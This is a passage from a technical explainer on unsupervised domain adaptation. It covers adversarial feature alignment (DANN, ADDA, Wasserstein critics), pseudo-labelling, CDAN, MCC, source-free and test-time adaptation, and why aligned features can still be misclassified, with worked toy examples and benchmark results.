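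A discriminator may also perform at chance because it has trained badly. A better check is to freeze the encoder and train new discriminators on its features, as Ganin and colleagues did for Amazon reviews. They found a lower estimated distance between domains with DANN than with a standard network. Even a divergence of zero does not show that the joint error is low, because the joint error depends on target labels.

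### DANN's first results

Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on a small artificial problem. The source was two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. Most of the standard network's hidden units roughly captured the rotation, and the main patterns in those units were missing from DANN's.

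Their image experiments used small convolutional networks. The table shows target accuracy.

| Source | Target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic house numbers | SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

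DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap to a network trained on target labels. The figures vary by experiment. The 2014 paper reports 81.5% accuracy on MNIST-M for the same method and 71.1% from SVHN to MNIST.

In the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, the source-only model had an accuracy of about 25% and DANN did not improve on it. Ganin and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how varied the source images are. A network trained on house numbers, which come in many colours and styles, produces overlapping features for the two datasets, whereas one trained on MNIST's plain handwritten digits produces strongly separated ones. The encoder trained on MNIST therefore started with little overlap and few correct predictions to help it align the two datasets.

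The gains on text were much smaller. Over 12 pairs of product categories in the Amazon reviews, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy and the same network without adaptation averaged 76.1%. Both did better on features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, with DANN at 81.3% and the unadapted network at 80.3%. Yet a classifier could tell the domains apart more easily from the autoencoder's features than from the raw word counts, which is odd given the theory. Features can therefore become more useful for the task even as they make the domains easier to distinguish.

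### Vanishing gradients and separate encoders

Adversarial training can stall when the discriminator becomes accurate too quickly. If the discriminator assigns a target example probability p of coming from the target domain, the gradient that the reversal layer sends back is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.001 when p = 0.999. The encoder therefore receives almost no signal for aligning the domains when they are furthest apart.

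One remedy is to swap the domain labels in the encoder's loss, so that the encoder lowers the discriminator's loss on the label "source" instead of raising it on the label "target". The gradient points the same way as before, but it is now proportional to p, which is 0.999 in this case. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) uses this loss in its method, ADDA. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried swapped labels and found no significant improvement, so the need for them may depend on the task.

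ADDA also uses a separate encoder for each domain. DANN's single encoder has to process both kinds of image with the same weights, which Tzeng and colleagues argue can make training harder. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train an encoder and head on the labelled source data, then freeze them.
2. Copy the encoder, and train the copy on target images until a discriminator can't distinguish its features from the frozen encoder's source features.
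3. Classify target images with the copy and the original head.

The target encoder must start from the source encoder's weights. It is trained without a classification loss, so if it started from random weights, it could match the source feature distribution while mapping target examples of one class to the features of another.

Freezing the source encoder also helps prevent oscillation. Tzeng and colleagues explain that when both distributions move, the discriminator can reverse its predictions after a good match, and the swapped-label loss then drives the features apart again. But the target encoder and discriminator can still oscillate when the source encoder is fixed. Let m be the difference between the target and source means and w the discriminator's weight on the feature. Suppose each step lowers m by 0.1w and raises w by 0.1m. Starting from m = 1 and w = 0, the means match after about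 16 steps, but w has grown to about 1.1, so the target features keep moving. After 32 steps, m is −1.17. Actual discriminator losses partly dampen these swings because they penalise a large weight once the domains overlap.

A single outlier can also disrupt training if it produces a very large gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on synthetic speech, describes capping the gradient's size as a remedy.

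Tzeng and colleagues compared ADDA with gradient reversal and with domain confusion, an earlier method that trains the encoder to bring the discriminator's outputs to 50%. The table gives each method's accuracy on the target digits.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Domain confusion | 79.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
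| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

The first two tasks used only about 2,000 images from each dataset, so the figures are not comparable with those for DeepJDOT. ADDA had a large lead on these two tasks but only a small one on the third.

In a harder test, ADDA adapted a classifier from colour photographs of household objects to depth-only images. Accuracy rose from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on target labels. The source-only model had labelled most of the depth images as pillows. After adaptation, accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it fell on pillows and nightstands. The adapted model still did not recognise three classes that the source-only model had never recognised.

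### A Wasserstein critic

For the best possible discriminator, the average loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that don't overlap. *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) describes ADDA's adversarial step as minimising this divergence. But once the distributions no longer overlap, the divergence barely changes with the distance between them. It is almost exactly ln 2 whether the target features are 10 or 20 units from the source, so moving them slightly closer has almost no effect on the loss.

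Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that features must travel to turn one distribution into the other. This is the optimal transport cost with plain distances in place of squared ones. A critic network f estimates it by maximising

(average f over source features) − (average f over target features)

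subject to the condition that the slope of f never exceeds 1. In the two-class example, f(z) = −z achieves the maximum, which is 1 for the new scanner. If the scanner had added 10, the maximum would be 10. The slope of f has the same size everywhere, so distant features receive as strong a gradient as near ones.

Shen and colleagues enforce the condition approximately by penalising slopes other than 1. They take five training steps on the critic for each step on the encoder, which makes the method slower than DANN. They also prove a bound like that of Ben-David and colleagues, with the divergence term replaced by 2KW, where W is the Wasserstein distance and K is the steepest slope that the classifiers can have. Dividing every feature by 10 would cut W to a tenth without changing the bound, because the head would then need a slope ten times as steep.

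On the Amazon reviews, the critic averaged 82.4%, against 80.7% for DANN, 82.2% for Deep CORAL and 77.8% without adaptation. On a small set of object photographs, it reached 92.7%, against 87.7% for DANN and 92.0% for MMD. The critic clearly outperformed the discriminator, but the simpler distances came close to it with less computation. Shen and colleagues searched over settings and reported each method's best result, which a developer without target labels couldn't identify. This may partly explain why DANN gained 2.9 points on the reviews here but only 0.2 when Ganin and colleagues chose its settings without target labels.

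### Disagreement between two heads

A domain discriminator responds to any difference between the domains, including a change in background colour that would never affect the predicted class. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaces it with a second classification head. The method first trains the encoder and both heads on source labels. It then holds the encoder fixed and trains the heads to make their predictions on target examples as different as possible while still classifying the source correctly. Finally, it holds the heads fixed and trains the encoder to reduce that difference.

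In the two-class example, heads with boundaries at −0.25 and 0.25 are both about 96% accurate on the source. They disagree on 6.1% of source examples but on 19.2% of target examples after the scanner change. The Ben-David divergence also compares disagreement on the source with disagreement on the target, so the method addresses that divergence more directly than DANN does. But the encoder can remove the disagreement by moving a target feature to either side of both boundaries, and the loss does not depend on whether that side is correct.

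The third step normally repeats several times, and the number of repetitions is another setting to choose. A gradient reversal layer can merge the steps into one. This version performed about as well in tests on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image.

In margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, a main head learns to classify, and an auxiliary head learns to agree with it on the source and disagree with it on the target. The encoder learns features that prevent the auxiliary head from doing both. MDD measures disagreement using margins, meaning how far the score for one class exceeds the scores for the others, rather than only counting differing predictions.

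*Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (Miralles, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2026) moved this contest from the predictions to the features just before them. Its second branch learns features that correlate with the main branch's on the source but not on the target. In theory, the best second branch has a correlation of p / (p + γq) at each point, where p and q are the source and target densities and γ is a weight. With γ = 1, this is the probability that an ideal domain discriminator would give to "source", so the second branch is in effect a domain discriminator.

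They trained networks to outline the liver in ordinary CT scans and tested them on cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan that doctors use during treatment. On a public dataset, the source-only network had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) of 66.5%. The new method reached 90.0% in its best run, close to the 91.4% of a network trained on target labels, and it commonly scored at least 88.5% across a wide range of settings. On both of their datasets, a network with an ordinary domain discriminator did better than one with MDD, which is based on newer theory.

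### Lost variation and contrastive training

An encoder can also fool a discriminator by deleting information. Suppose tumours stain darker than normal tissue, and a new hospital stains everything darker. Darkness then helps predict both the class and the hospital. The encoder can make the hospitals indistinguishable by discarding darkness, and the class loss will hardly rise if other features are enough to classify the source data. Those features may be less reliable on the target data. One response is to give the discriminator the predicted class as well. Another is to stop training early, since target accuracy under DANN can peak and then fall.

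Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed a third response in October 2026. Their method, JCAR, first trains the encoder on source and target images without any class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. A contrastive loss rewards similar features for copies of the same image and different features for different images. In the version that their theory covers, the loss for an image with features z is

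ln(1 + e^(z · z⁻ − z · z⁺))

where z⁺ comes from an altered copy of that image and z⁻ from another image. If the encoder sent every image to the same point, the loss would be stuck at ln 2, so this term discourages the encoder from erasing what distinguishes one image from another. A domain discriminator with gradient reversal acts on the same features. Afterwards, JCAR freezes the encoder and trains a head on the source labels.

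The next table shows target accuracy averaged over six source-target pairs per dataset. Office-Home contains everyday objects in 65 classes, and DomainNet has 345 classes in styles such as photographs and sketches. Pretrained encoders were first trained on a large set of labelled images. ResNet is a convolutional network, and ViT-B is a transformer.

| Dataset and starting weights | ResNet, source-only | ResNet, DANN | ViT-B, source-only | ViT-B, JCAR |
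|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, random | 15.3% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Office-Home, random | 9.7% | 9.3% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| Office-31, pretrained | 72.0% | 73.5% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Office-Home, pretrained | 53.8% | 53.6% | 80.6% | 74.7% |
| DomainNet, pretrained | 32.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% | 37.1% |

JCAR helped only with random starting weights, where accuracy was too low for practical use. With ResNet on Office-31, it beat DANN on four of the six pairs but had a lower average, 24.7%. With pretrained weights, it was less accurate than the source-only ViT-B on all 18 pairs. Training without labels for 800 passes through the data may have overwritten useful pretrained features. The contrastive loss also had few images to compare, because each batch held only 8 or 16.

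With a pretrained encoder, the method that Jiao and colleagues tested improved accuracy only when three Office-Home domains were combined to classify clip art, from 64.4% to 71.6%. They did not test the contrastive loss, the discriminator and the freezing separately, so it is unclear which helped or hurt. With pretrained weights, DANN's average results ranged from slightly worse than the source-only ResNet on Office-Home to 10.4 points better on DomainNet.

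## Aligning classes with the model's own predictions

Source and target features can match perfectly, as measured by MMD or a domain discriminator, even if the target dogs lie where the source cats are. Class-aware methods are meant to prevent this by using the model's own predictions to choose which examples to match. On standard image benchmarks they have recovered more accuracy than whole-distribution alignment, but training on a wrong prediction tends to reinforce it.

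### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's prediction on an unlabelled example, which training then treats as the true label. One simple procedure uses pseudo-labels to move a boundary:

1. Label every target example with the current boundary.
2. Average the features in each of the two groups.
3. Put the new boundary midway between the averages, and repeat.

In the two-class example, the new scanner centres class A on 0 and class B on 2, so the old boundary at 0 classifies 75% of examples correctly. The lower half of class A falls below the boundary, with an average of −0.40. The upper half of class A and practically all of class B fall above it, with a combined average of 1.47. The midpoint between these averages is 0.53, and a boundary there classifies 92.8% of examples correctly. One round of the procedure therefore improves accuracy by almost 18 points, even though a third of the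 examples it labelled B belong to class A.

The table shows what happens over several rounds, and for scanners that move both classes further.

| Move of both classes | Old boundary | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 75.0% | 92.8% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| +2 | 51.1% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 97.1% |
| +4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

These figures assume unlimited target data. After a move of +2, the old boundary assigns only 1.1% of target examples to A. That is enough, because the average of a group doesn't depend on its size, but a sample of 50 would probably contain none. After a move of +4, the old boundary assigns only about one example in two billion to A, so there is no group to average and the procedure can't start.

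The procedure assumes that each class forms one compact cluster and that the old boundary puts the two averages in the right order. If the scanner had swapped the classes, the procedure would settle on the same boundary and get 97.7% of the labels wrong.

### Thresholds and self-reinforcing errors

With a neural network, developers usually train on pseudo-labels directly. The loss is the average of

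−ln p(ŷ | x)

over target examples, where ŷ is the class that the model currently finds most probable. Many methods include only examples for which this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. FixMatch, which Sagawa and colleagues later ran on *WILDS*, also takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains on a heavily altered copy.

Suppose the scanner has moved a class A example to z = 0.5. The head gives it a 98.2% probability of being a B, which passes the threshold. Training on that pseudo-label pushes the feature further up, along with the features of similar examples, because they pass through the same encoder. In the next round the model is more confident about all of them, and some that were below the threshold now pass it.

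A threshold of 0.95 removes the examples between −0.37 and 0.37. After the move of +1, this raises the share of correct pseudo-labels from 75% to 84%. But it also removes more than half of class A and almost none of class B, so the share of examples with the label A falls from 25% to 16%. For this reason, some later methods set a separate threshold for each class. After the move of +4, a threshold has no effect, because the head gives a typical A example a probability of B indistinguishable from 1.

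Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measured how far a network can correct its pseudo-labels. For the four harder tasks in Office-31, they obtained the first labels by clustering the target features. A network trained on these labels without updating them was exactly as accurate as the clustering, at 79.8%, because it was flexible enough to learn the mistakes too. Updating the labels during training raised accuracy to 83.4%. Using them to measure distances between classes, instead of as training labels, raised it to 86.1%.

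### A discriminator that receives the predicted class

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced CDAN (conditional domain adversarial network), which trains in the same way as DANN but gives the domain discriminator the product of each feature and each class probability. When a prediction is certain, the products for the predicted class equal the features and all the others are 0. The discriminator therefore compares the domains roughly class by class.

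Suppose a scanner spreads the two classes apart, moving A from −1 to −1.5 and B from 1 to 1.5. The overall mean of z is still 0, so a logistic regression that receives only z can't tell the domains apart. It can if it receives the products z × p(A) and z × p(B), which average about −0.5 and 0.5 on the source and −0.75 and 0.75 on the target. Placing z and the probabilities side by side would not help, because their separate averages are the same in both domains. Long and colleagues found that this simpler input worked badly.

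They also weighted each example in the domain loss by

1 + e^(−H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

H is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and highest when the model assigns every class the same probability. The weight is 2 for a certain prediction and never falls below 1, so it only mildly favors confident predictions. On Office-Home with ResNet-50, DANN reached 57.6% accuracy, CDAN 63.8%, and CDAN with these weights 65.8%. The weighted version gained 8.2 points over DANN on Office-Home and 5.5 on Office-31, which has fewer than half as many classes.

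Like DANN, CDAN can match target examples to the wrong source class. The head computes its predictions from the features, so they give a sufficiently flexible discriminator no new information. If the encoder places target examples of class A on source examples of class B, the head predicts B for them, and the products match perfectly. CDAN makes class structure easier for the discriminator to use, but it relies on the predictions being mostly right. There can also be many thousands of products. Above 4,096, Long and colleagues replace them with a shorter random approximation, which scored 0.7 to 1.3 points lower on Office-31.

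Researchers were still applying CDAN to new kinds of data in 2026. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses it on sound recordings from different devices, and *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses it on quantum data.

### Class-by-class distances

The contrastive adaptation network of Kang and colleagues splits MMD by class. Let D(c, c′) be the squared MMD between source examples of class c and target examples with pseudo-label c′. The network is trained on source labels as usual, plus 0.3 times

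(average of D(c, c) over classes) − (average of D(c, c′) over pairs of different classes)

The first average draws each target class towards the source class of the same name, and the second pushes different classes apart.

The pseudo-labels come from clustering. The algorithm places one centre at the mean of each source class, assigns each target example to the centre at the smallest angle, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps. It can then drop examples far from any centre, and whole classes with too few examples left. More examples and classes pass this filter as training proceeds. The algorithm clusters again after a number of training steps on the loss above. Each batch contains the same classes from both domains, because no distance can be computed for a class that appears in only one.

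VisDA-2017, in which a classifier moves from computer-generated images to photographs, is an important test for these methods. Damodaran and colleagues also used it for DeepJDOT. The full method's accuracy averaged 87.2% over the classes. It fell to 83.9% without the term that pushes classes apart, to 81.6% with ordinary batches, and to 77.5% when the pseudo-labels came from the network's current outputs instead of clustering. How the labels were made therefore mattered more than the exact form of the distance.

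A few wrong labels hardly change the distance, because it averages over many examples. Kang and colleagues checked this on one Office-31 task by recomputing the distance with the true target labels. With their method it fell steadily during training, whereas under JAN it soon levelled off at a high value. But if most examples of a target class have the wrong label, the same loss pulls them towards the wrong source class.

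### Penalising confusion between classes

A source-only model on VisDA-2017 mistakes more than a quarter of the cars for trucks. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation*, built a loss from this kind of error, called MCC. It uses only the predictions on a batch of target examples and doesn't compare the domains at all:

1. Soften the predicted probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a constant, the temperature, because networks tend to be overconfident.
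2. Give each example a weight w_i, based on 1 + e^(−H) as in CDAN, so that clearer predictions count for more.
3. For each pair of classes, compute C_jk = Σ_i w_i p_ij p_ik, where p_ij is the probability of class j for example i. This is large when many examples are torn between j and k.
4. Divide each row of the table C by its total, add up the entries off the diagonal, and divide by the number of classes.

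For example, the model might give one image a 90% probability of being a car and 10% of being a truck, and a second image 60% and 40%. If the images have equal weights, C is 1.17 for car with car, 0.33 for car with truck and 0.17 for truck with truck. The off-diagonal shares are 0.33 / 1.50 = 0.22 and 0.33 / 0.50 = 0.66, and the loss is their average, 0.44. The loss would be close to 0 if the model were nearly certain that one image was a car and the other a truck.

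Unlike entropy minimization, MCC penalizes a model for predicting the same class for every image. A model that confidently predicts "car" for everything has an entropy of almost 0 but an MCC loss of 0.5, the same as a model that gives every image even odds. The loss is this high because dividing by the row totals makes the truck class count as much as the car class, even though the model never predicts "truck". More generally, any batch in which all predictions are identical has an MCC loss of (K − 1) / K, where K is the number of classes.

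The results fit this difference. On VisDA-2017, minimising entropy raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 57.0% but lowered accuracy on plants from 81.0% to 46.5%. MCC reached 78.8% on average and 89.4% on plants. Developers can also add MCC to an alignment method. On Office-31, adding it raised DANN's accuracy from 82.2% to 89.4% and CDAN's from 87.7% to 89.2%, while adding entropy minimisation slightly lowered CDAN's accuracy. MCC assumes that the right class is usually among the few to which the model gives high probability. A confident mistake contributes almost nothing to the loss, so MCC does little to reinforce or correct it.

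### Adapting without the source data

Hospitals often can't share patients' images, but they may be able to share a trained network. The network is also much smaller than the data. A VisDA-2017 model takes up 173 megabytes, while the source images take up 7.9 gigabytes. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) developed SHOT (source hypothesis transfer) for this case in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*. SHOT freezes the head and trains only the encoder, using only target data. The head still encodes where the source classes were, so target features should resemble source features if the head assigns each one confidently to a class and spreads them evenly across the classes.

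SHOT minimises the sum of three terms:

- the average entropy H(p) of the predictions on target examples
- Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c, where p̄ is the average of all the predictions (lowest when the model predicts every class equally often)
- β times a pseudo-label loss, with β = 0.3 in most experiments

SHOT produces its pseudo-labels in much the same way as in the two-class example. It averages the target features for each class, weighting each example by its probability of belonging to that class, and gives each example the label of the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages and labels once. Liang and colleagues found that further rounds weren't needed.

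The second term is essential. On Office-Home, minimising entropy alone lowered accuracy from the source-only model's 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the second term raised it to 70.5%, and also using the pseudo-labels raised it to 71.8%.

The two-class example shows why. Entropy is highest for features near the boundary, so lowering it moves the boundary to where there are few target features. Suppose training can only move the boundary, in small steps. If the scanner adds 0.8, class A centres on −0.2, and the old boundary lies just above the peak of that class. There are fewer features further up, so the boundary moves up into the gap between the classes and accuracy rises from 82.8% to 97.7%. If the scanner adds 1.2, class A centres on 0.2 and the old boundary lies just below the peak. The boundary then moves down until the model classifies every example as B, and accuracy falls from 67.2% to 50%.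 The balance term prevents this in the second case. The model predicts B for most examples, so the term pulls the boundary up, over the peak and into the gap. If the scanner adds 4, the term is too weak to help, because the model gives every target example at most a tiny probability of being an A.

Balancing the predictions assumes that the target classes are about equally common. Suppose the scanner has caused no shift, but 90% of target examples belong to class B. The first two terms of SHOT's loss would then move the boundary from 0 to about 0.85, well into class B's region, and accuracy would fall from 97.7% to about two thirds.

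The next table compares the methods, with source-only accuracy followed by adapted accuracy. The encoder is ResNet-50, or the deeper ResNet-101 for VisDA-2017.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 76.1% → 82.2% | 46.1% → 57.6% | 52.4% → 57.4% |
| CDAN | 76.1% → 87.7% | 46.1% → 65.8% | 52.4% → 73.9% |
| MCC | 76.1% → 89.4% | – | 52.4% → 78.8% |
| Contrastive adaptation network | 76.1% → 90.6% | – | 49.4% → 87.2% |
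| SHOT | 79.3% → 88.6% | 60.2% → 71.8% | 46.6% → 82.9% |

SHOT did about as well as methods that used the source data throughout. But on Office-Home, its source-only model was already more accurate than the adapted DANN because of a different design of the last layers and softened training labels, so much of SHOT's lead over older methods on that dataset comes from better source training. SHOT also lowered accuracy on some classes, which the averages don't show. On VisDA-2017, it raised accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 58.2% but lowered it on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020) describes a later version, SHOT++, which adds a stage of semi-supervised learning within the target data.

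An owner may not want to share even the network, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from it. *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only a label and a confidence from an online service, such as "dog, 0.4". The method spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other classes, mixes in labels from class averages, and trains a new network on the result. A second stage adjusts the scores of classes that the network predicts too often.

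The new network learns from a slow teacher, here a running average of its own past predictions on each example. Suppose each update keeps 90% of the stored prediction and adds 10% of the new one. If the network's probability for the right class suddenly drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the stored value takes seven updates to fall below 0.5. A brief mistake therefore has little effect on training, but the average eventually reflects any mistake the network makes every time, so a slow teacher can't correct a consistent bias.

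### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use, one batch of target inputs at a time. The best-known method is *Tent* (2020), whose loss is the average entropy of the predictions on the current batch. A batch normalisation layer ends by multiplying each normalised value by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, Tent changes only these scales and shifts. It also normalises with the statistics of the target batch, much as AdaBN does.

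Tent limits the damage by changing so few parameters, but it can still collapse in the way described above because it has no balance term. Low entropy is also weak evidence of success, since doubling every feature in the two-class example would lower the entropy without changing any predicted label.

Several methods try to make this safer. EATA skips high-entropy examples because adapting to them can reduce accuracy, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes. SAR also filters examples, and it looks for weights that keep prediction entropy low even when the weights change slightly. If the model still starts to fail, SAR resets it. MEMO adapts to each image separately, using several altered copies of it, then restores the original weights.

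The results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and many papers don't explain how these settings were chosen. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) ran seven methods on five datasets with many settings each. The table gives accuracy for the median setting and for the best setting, which a developer could identify only with target labels. CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C contain artificially corrupted images, and the others contain natural images or artwork.

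| Dataset | Source-only | Tent, best | Tent, median | MEMO, best | MEMO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-C | 53.6% | 60.2% | 54.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7% | 52.2% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 62.7% |

Tent helped a good deal on corrupted images and hardly at all on ImageNetV2, and it made results worse on DomainNet-126 even with its best setting. AdaContrast, at 56.5%, was the only one of the seven methods to beat the source-only model there. The batches contained just ten images, which makes the recomputed statistics noisy and may have put Tent at a disadvantage. MEMO was the least sensitive to its settings, probably because its errors can't accumulate from one image to the next, but it was about ten times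 slower than the others.

Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy gave Tent an accuracy of 1.5% on ImageNet-C and 5.3% on CIFAR100-C, because the models with the lowest entropy had collapsed. EATA likewise fell to 2.0% on ImageNet-C, despite its filter. With labels for 100 random target images, Cygert and colleagues could usually choose a setting whose accuracy was within a percentage point of the best.

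Longer use made collapse more likely. When they repeated the CIFAR100-C images ten times, Tent still reached 60.4% with its best setting, but only 28.7% with a setting that was chosen on another dataset and had worked well on the shorter run.

### Newer results

Recent methods still rely on pseudo-labels, but many get help from large models trained by others on far more data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, start from CLIP, a model that can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They fine-tune one copy on each of several source domains and combine the copies' predictions into pseudo-labels. Training begins with the classes whose images best match their descriptions and moves on to harder ones, carrying over only confident examples. This order is meant to keep early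 mistakes from spreading. Average accuracy was 91.8% on Office-Home but 64.1% on DomainNet, which remains difficult even with pseudo-labels from a strong model.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, point out that the number of wrong pseudo-labels grows with the gap between the domains. With earlier source-free methods, the same source model could reach over 90% accuracy on one Office-Home target and about 60% on another. Their method keeps the pseudo-labels of low-entropy examples. It divides the remaining images evenly among the classes, regardless of content, and uses an image generator to redraw each one as its assigned class in the style of the target domain. The redrawn images therefore have known labels and are balanced across classes. The method beat the previous best by 18.6 points when adapting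 from photographs to clip art, one of the hardest Office-Home tasks. Some of that gain must come from information about the classes already contained in the generator.

*VirDA* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) reduces the number of parameters trained during adaptation by keeping the encoder frozen. It trains a small layer that adds a pattern to each input image, together with a new head for each domain. The losses combine a domain discriminator with a term that matches the uncertainty of each predicted class across domains. Two further terms keep predictions consistent when the image changes slightly. On Office-31, VirDA reached 92.8% accuracy with 1.5 million trained parameters. The most accurate method in the paper's comparison scored 2.2 points higher but trained nearly 60 times as many parameters.

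## Why aligned features can still be misclassified

Alignment makes source and target features similar overall, but a classifier head trained on the source is reliable on the target only if each target class lies where the same source class lies in feature space. This can fail if the class proportions differ, if a class is missing from one domain or if the encoder has discarded information needed to classify target examples. Researchers have developed remedies for all three problems. Those for differing class proportions have the most evidence behind them, but they require a model whose initial predictions on the target are mostly right.

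### A perfect match with every label wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. All other inputs belong to class 0. A single rule that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and class 0 elsewhere classifies both domains perfectly.

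Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The features of both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the upper half of this range contains class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target, and the lower half contains the reverse. Whatever the head predicts for a given feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the source and target error rates always add to 100%. A head that is perfect on the source therefore gets every target example wrong. Without adaptation, a threshold at −0.5 would put every target input in class 1 and be right half the time.

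This is consistent with the Ben-David bound, which adds the source error, half the divergence and the joint error λ. For the family of rules that predict class 1 inside some interval, the best rule before alignment has a source error of 0, half the divergence is 1 and λ is 0. After alignment, the source error can still be 0 and the divergence is 0, but λ is 1. The bound stays at 100% because alignment raises λ by as much as it lowers the divergence term. Unlabelled data can be used to estimate the divergence term but not λ.

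A better encoder would replace each target input x with 2 − x, which puts class 1 in the upper half in both domains. Unlabelled data can't show whether this map or the one that preserves the order of the inputs is correct. Optimal transport selects the map that moves the inputs least, which here is the wrong one: preserving the order takes an average squared distance of 4, and reversing it takes 4.33.

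Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound of their own:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + disagreement between the correct rules

The last term is the rate at which the correct source rule and the correct target rule give different labels, measured on whichever domain gives the lower rate. (The divergence is also defined slightly differently.) Unlike λ, this term doesn't depend on the family of classifiers, and it is zero under covariate shift. In the example, however, alignment raises it from 50% on the raw inputs to 100% on the features. Estimating it also requires target labels, so the bound explains the failure, but a developer without those labels can't use it to detect the failure.

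### Different class proportions

The counterexample needs an unlucky encoder. When class proportions differ between the domains, full alignment causes errors whichever encoder the training finds.

In the two-class example, suppose the new scanner adds 1 to every feature, as before, but 90% of target examples now belong to class B. The source-only model is right on half of class A and almost all of class B, so its accuracy is 95%. The average target feature is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the average source feature is 0. Matching the means therefore subtracts 1.8, although the scanner added only 1. This moves the center of class A to −1.8 and the center of class B to 0.2, so more than a third of class B falls below the boundary and accuracy drops to 69%. Matching the variances too wouldn't change the accuracy, because stretching the features around 0 doesn't move any of them across 0.

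Full matching is worse still. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the head must assign the same share of examples to class B in both. Call that share r. When the true share is 50%, the error rate is at least |r − 0.5|, because a head can only predict too many or too few Bs by getting some examples wrong. When the true share is 90%, it is at least |r − 0.9|. So

source error + target error ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

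*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proved this limit for a source error of zero, where the target error is at least the difference between the two shares. In one dimension, the order-preserving map that fully matches the target features to the source puts the boundary near the middle of class B. The source error stays at 2.3% and the target error is 40%, so their sum of 42.3% is just above the limit.

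Matching only the feature means can bring the total error below the 40% limit, because the matched features still have different distributions. In this example, the head assigns 50% of source examples and 59% of target examples to class B, and its source and target errors add up to 33.3%. In general, a gap between the predicted shares lowers the limit by the size of that gap. Here the gap is 9 percentage points, so the limit falls to 31%.

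Zhao and colleagues have a more general theorem:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (√J_Y − √J_Z)²

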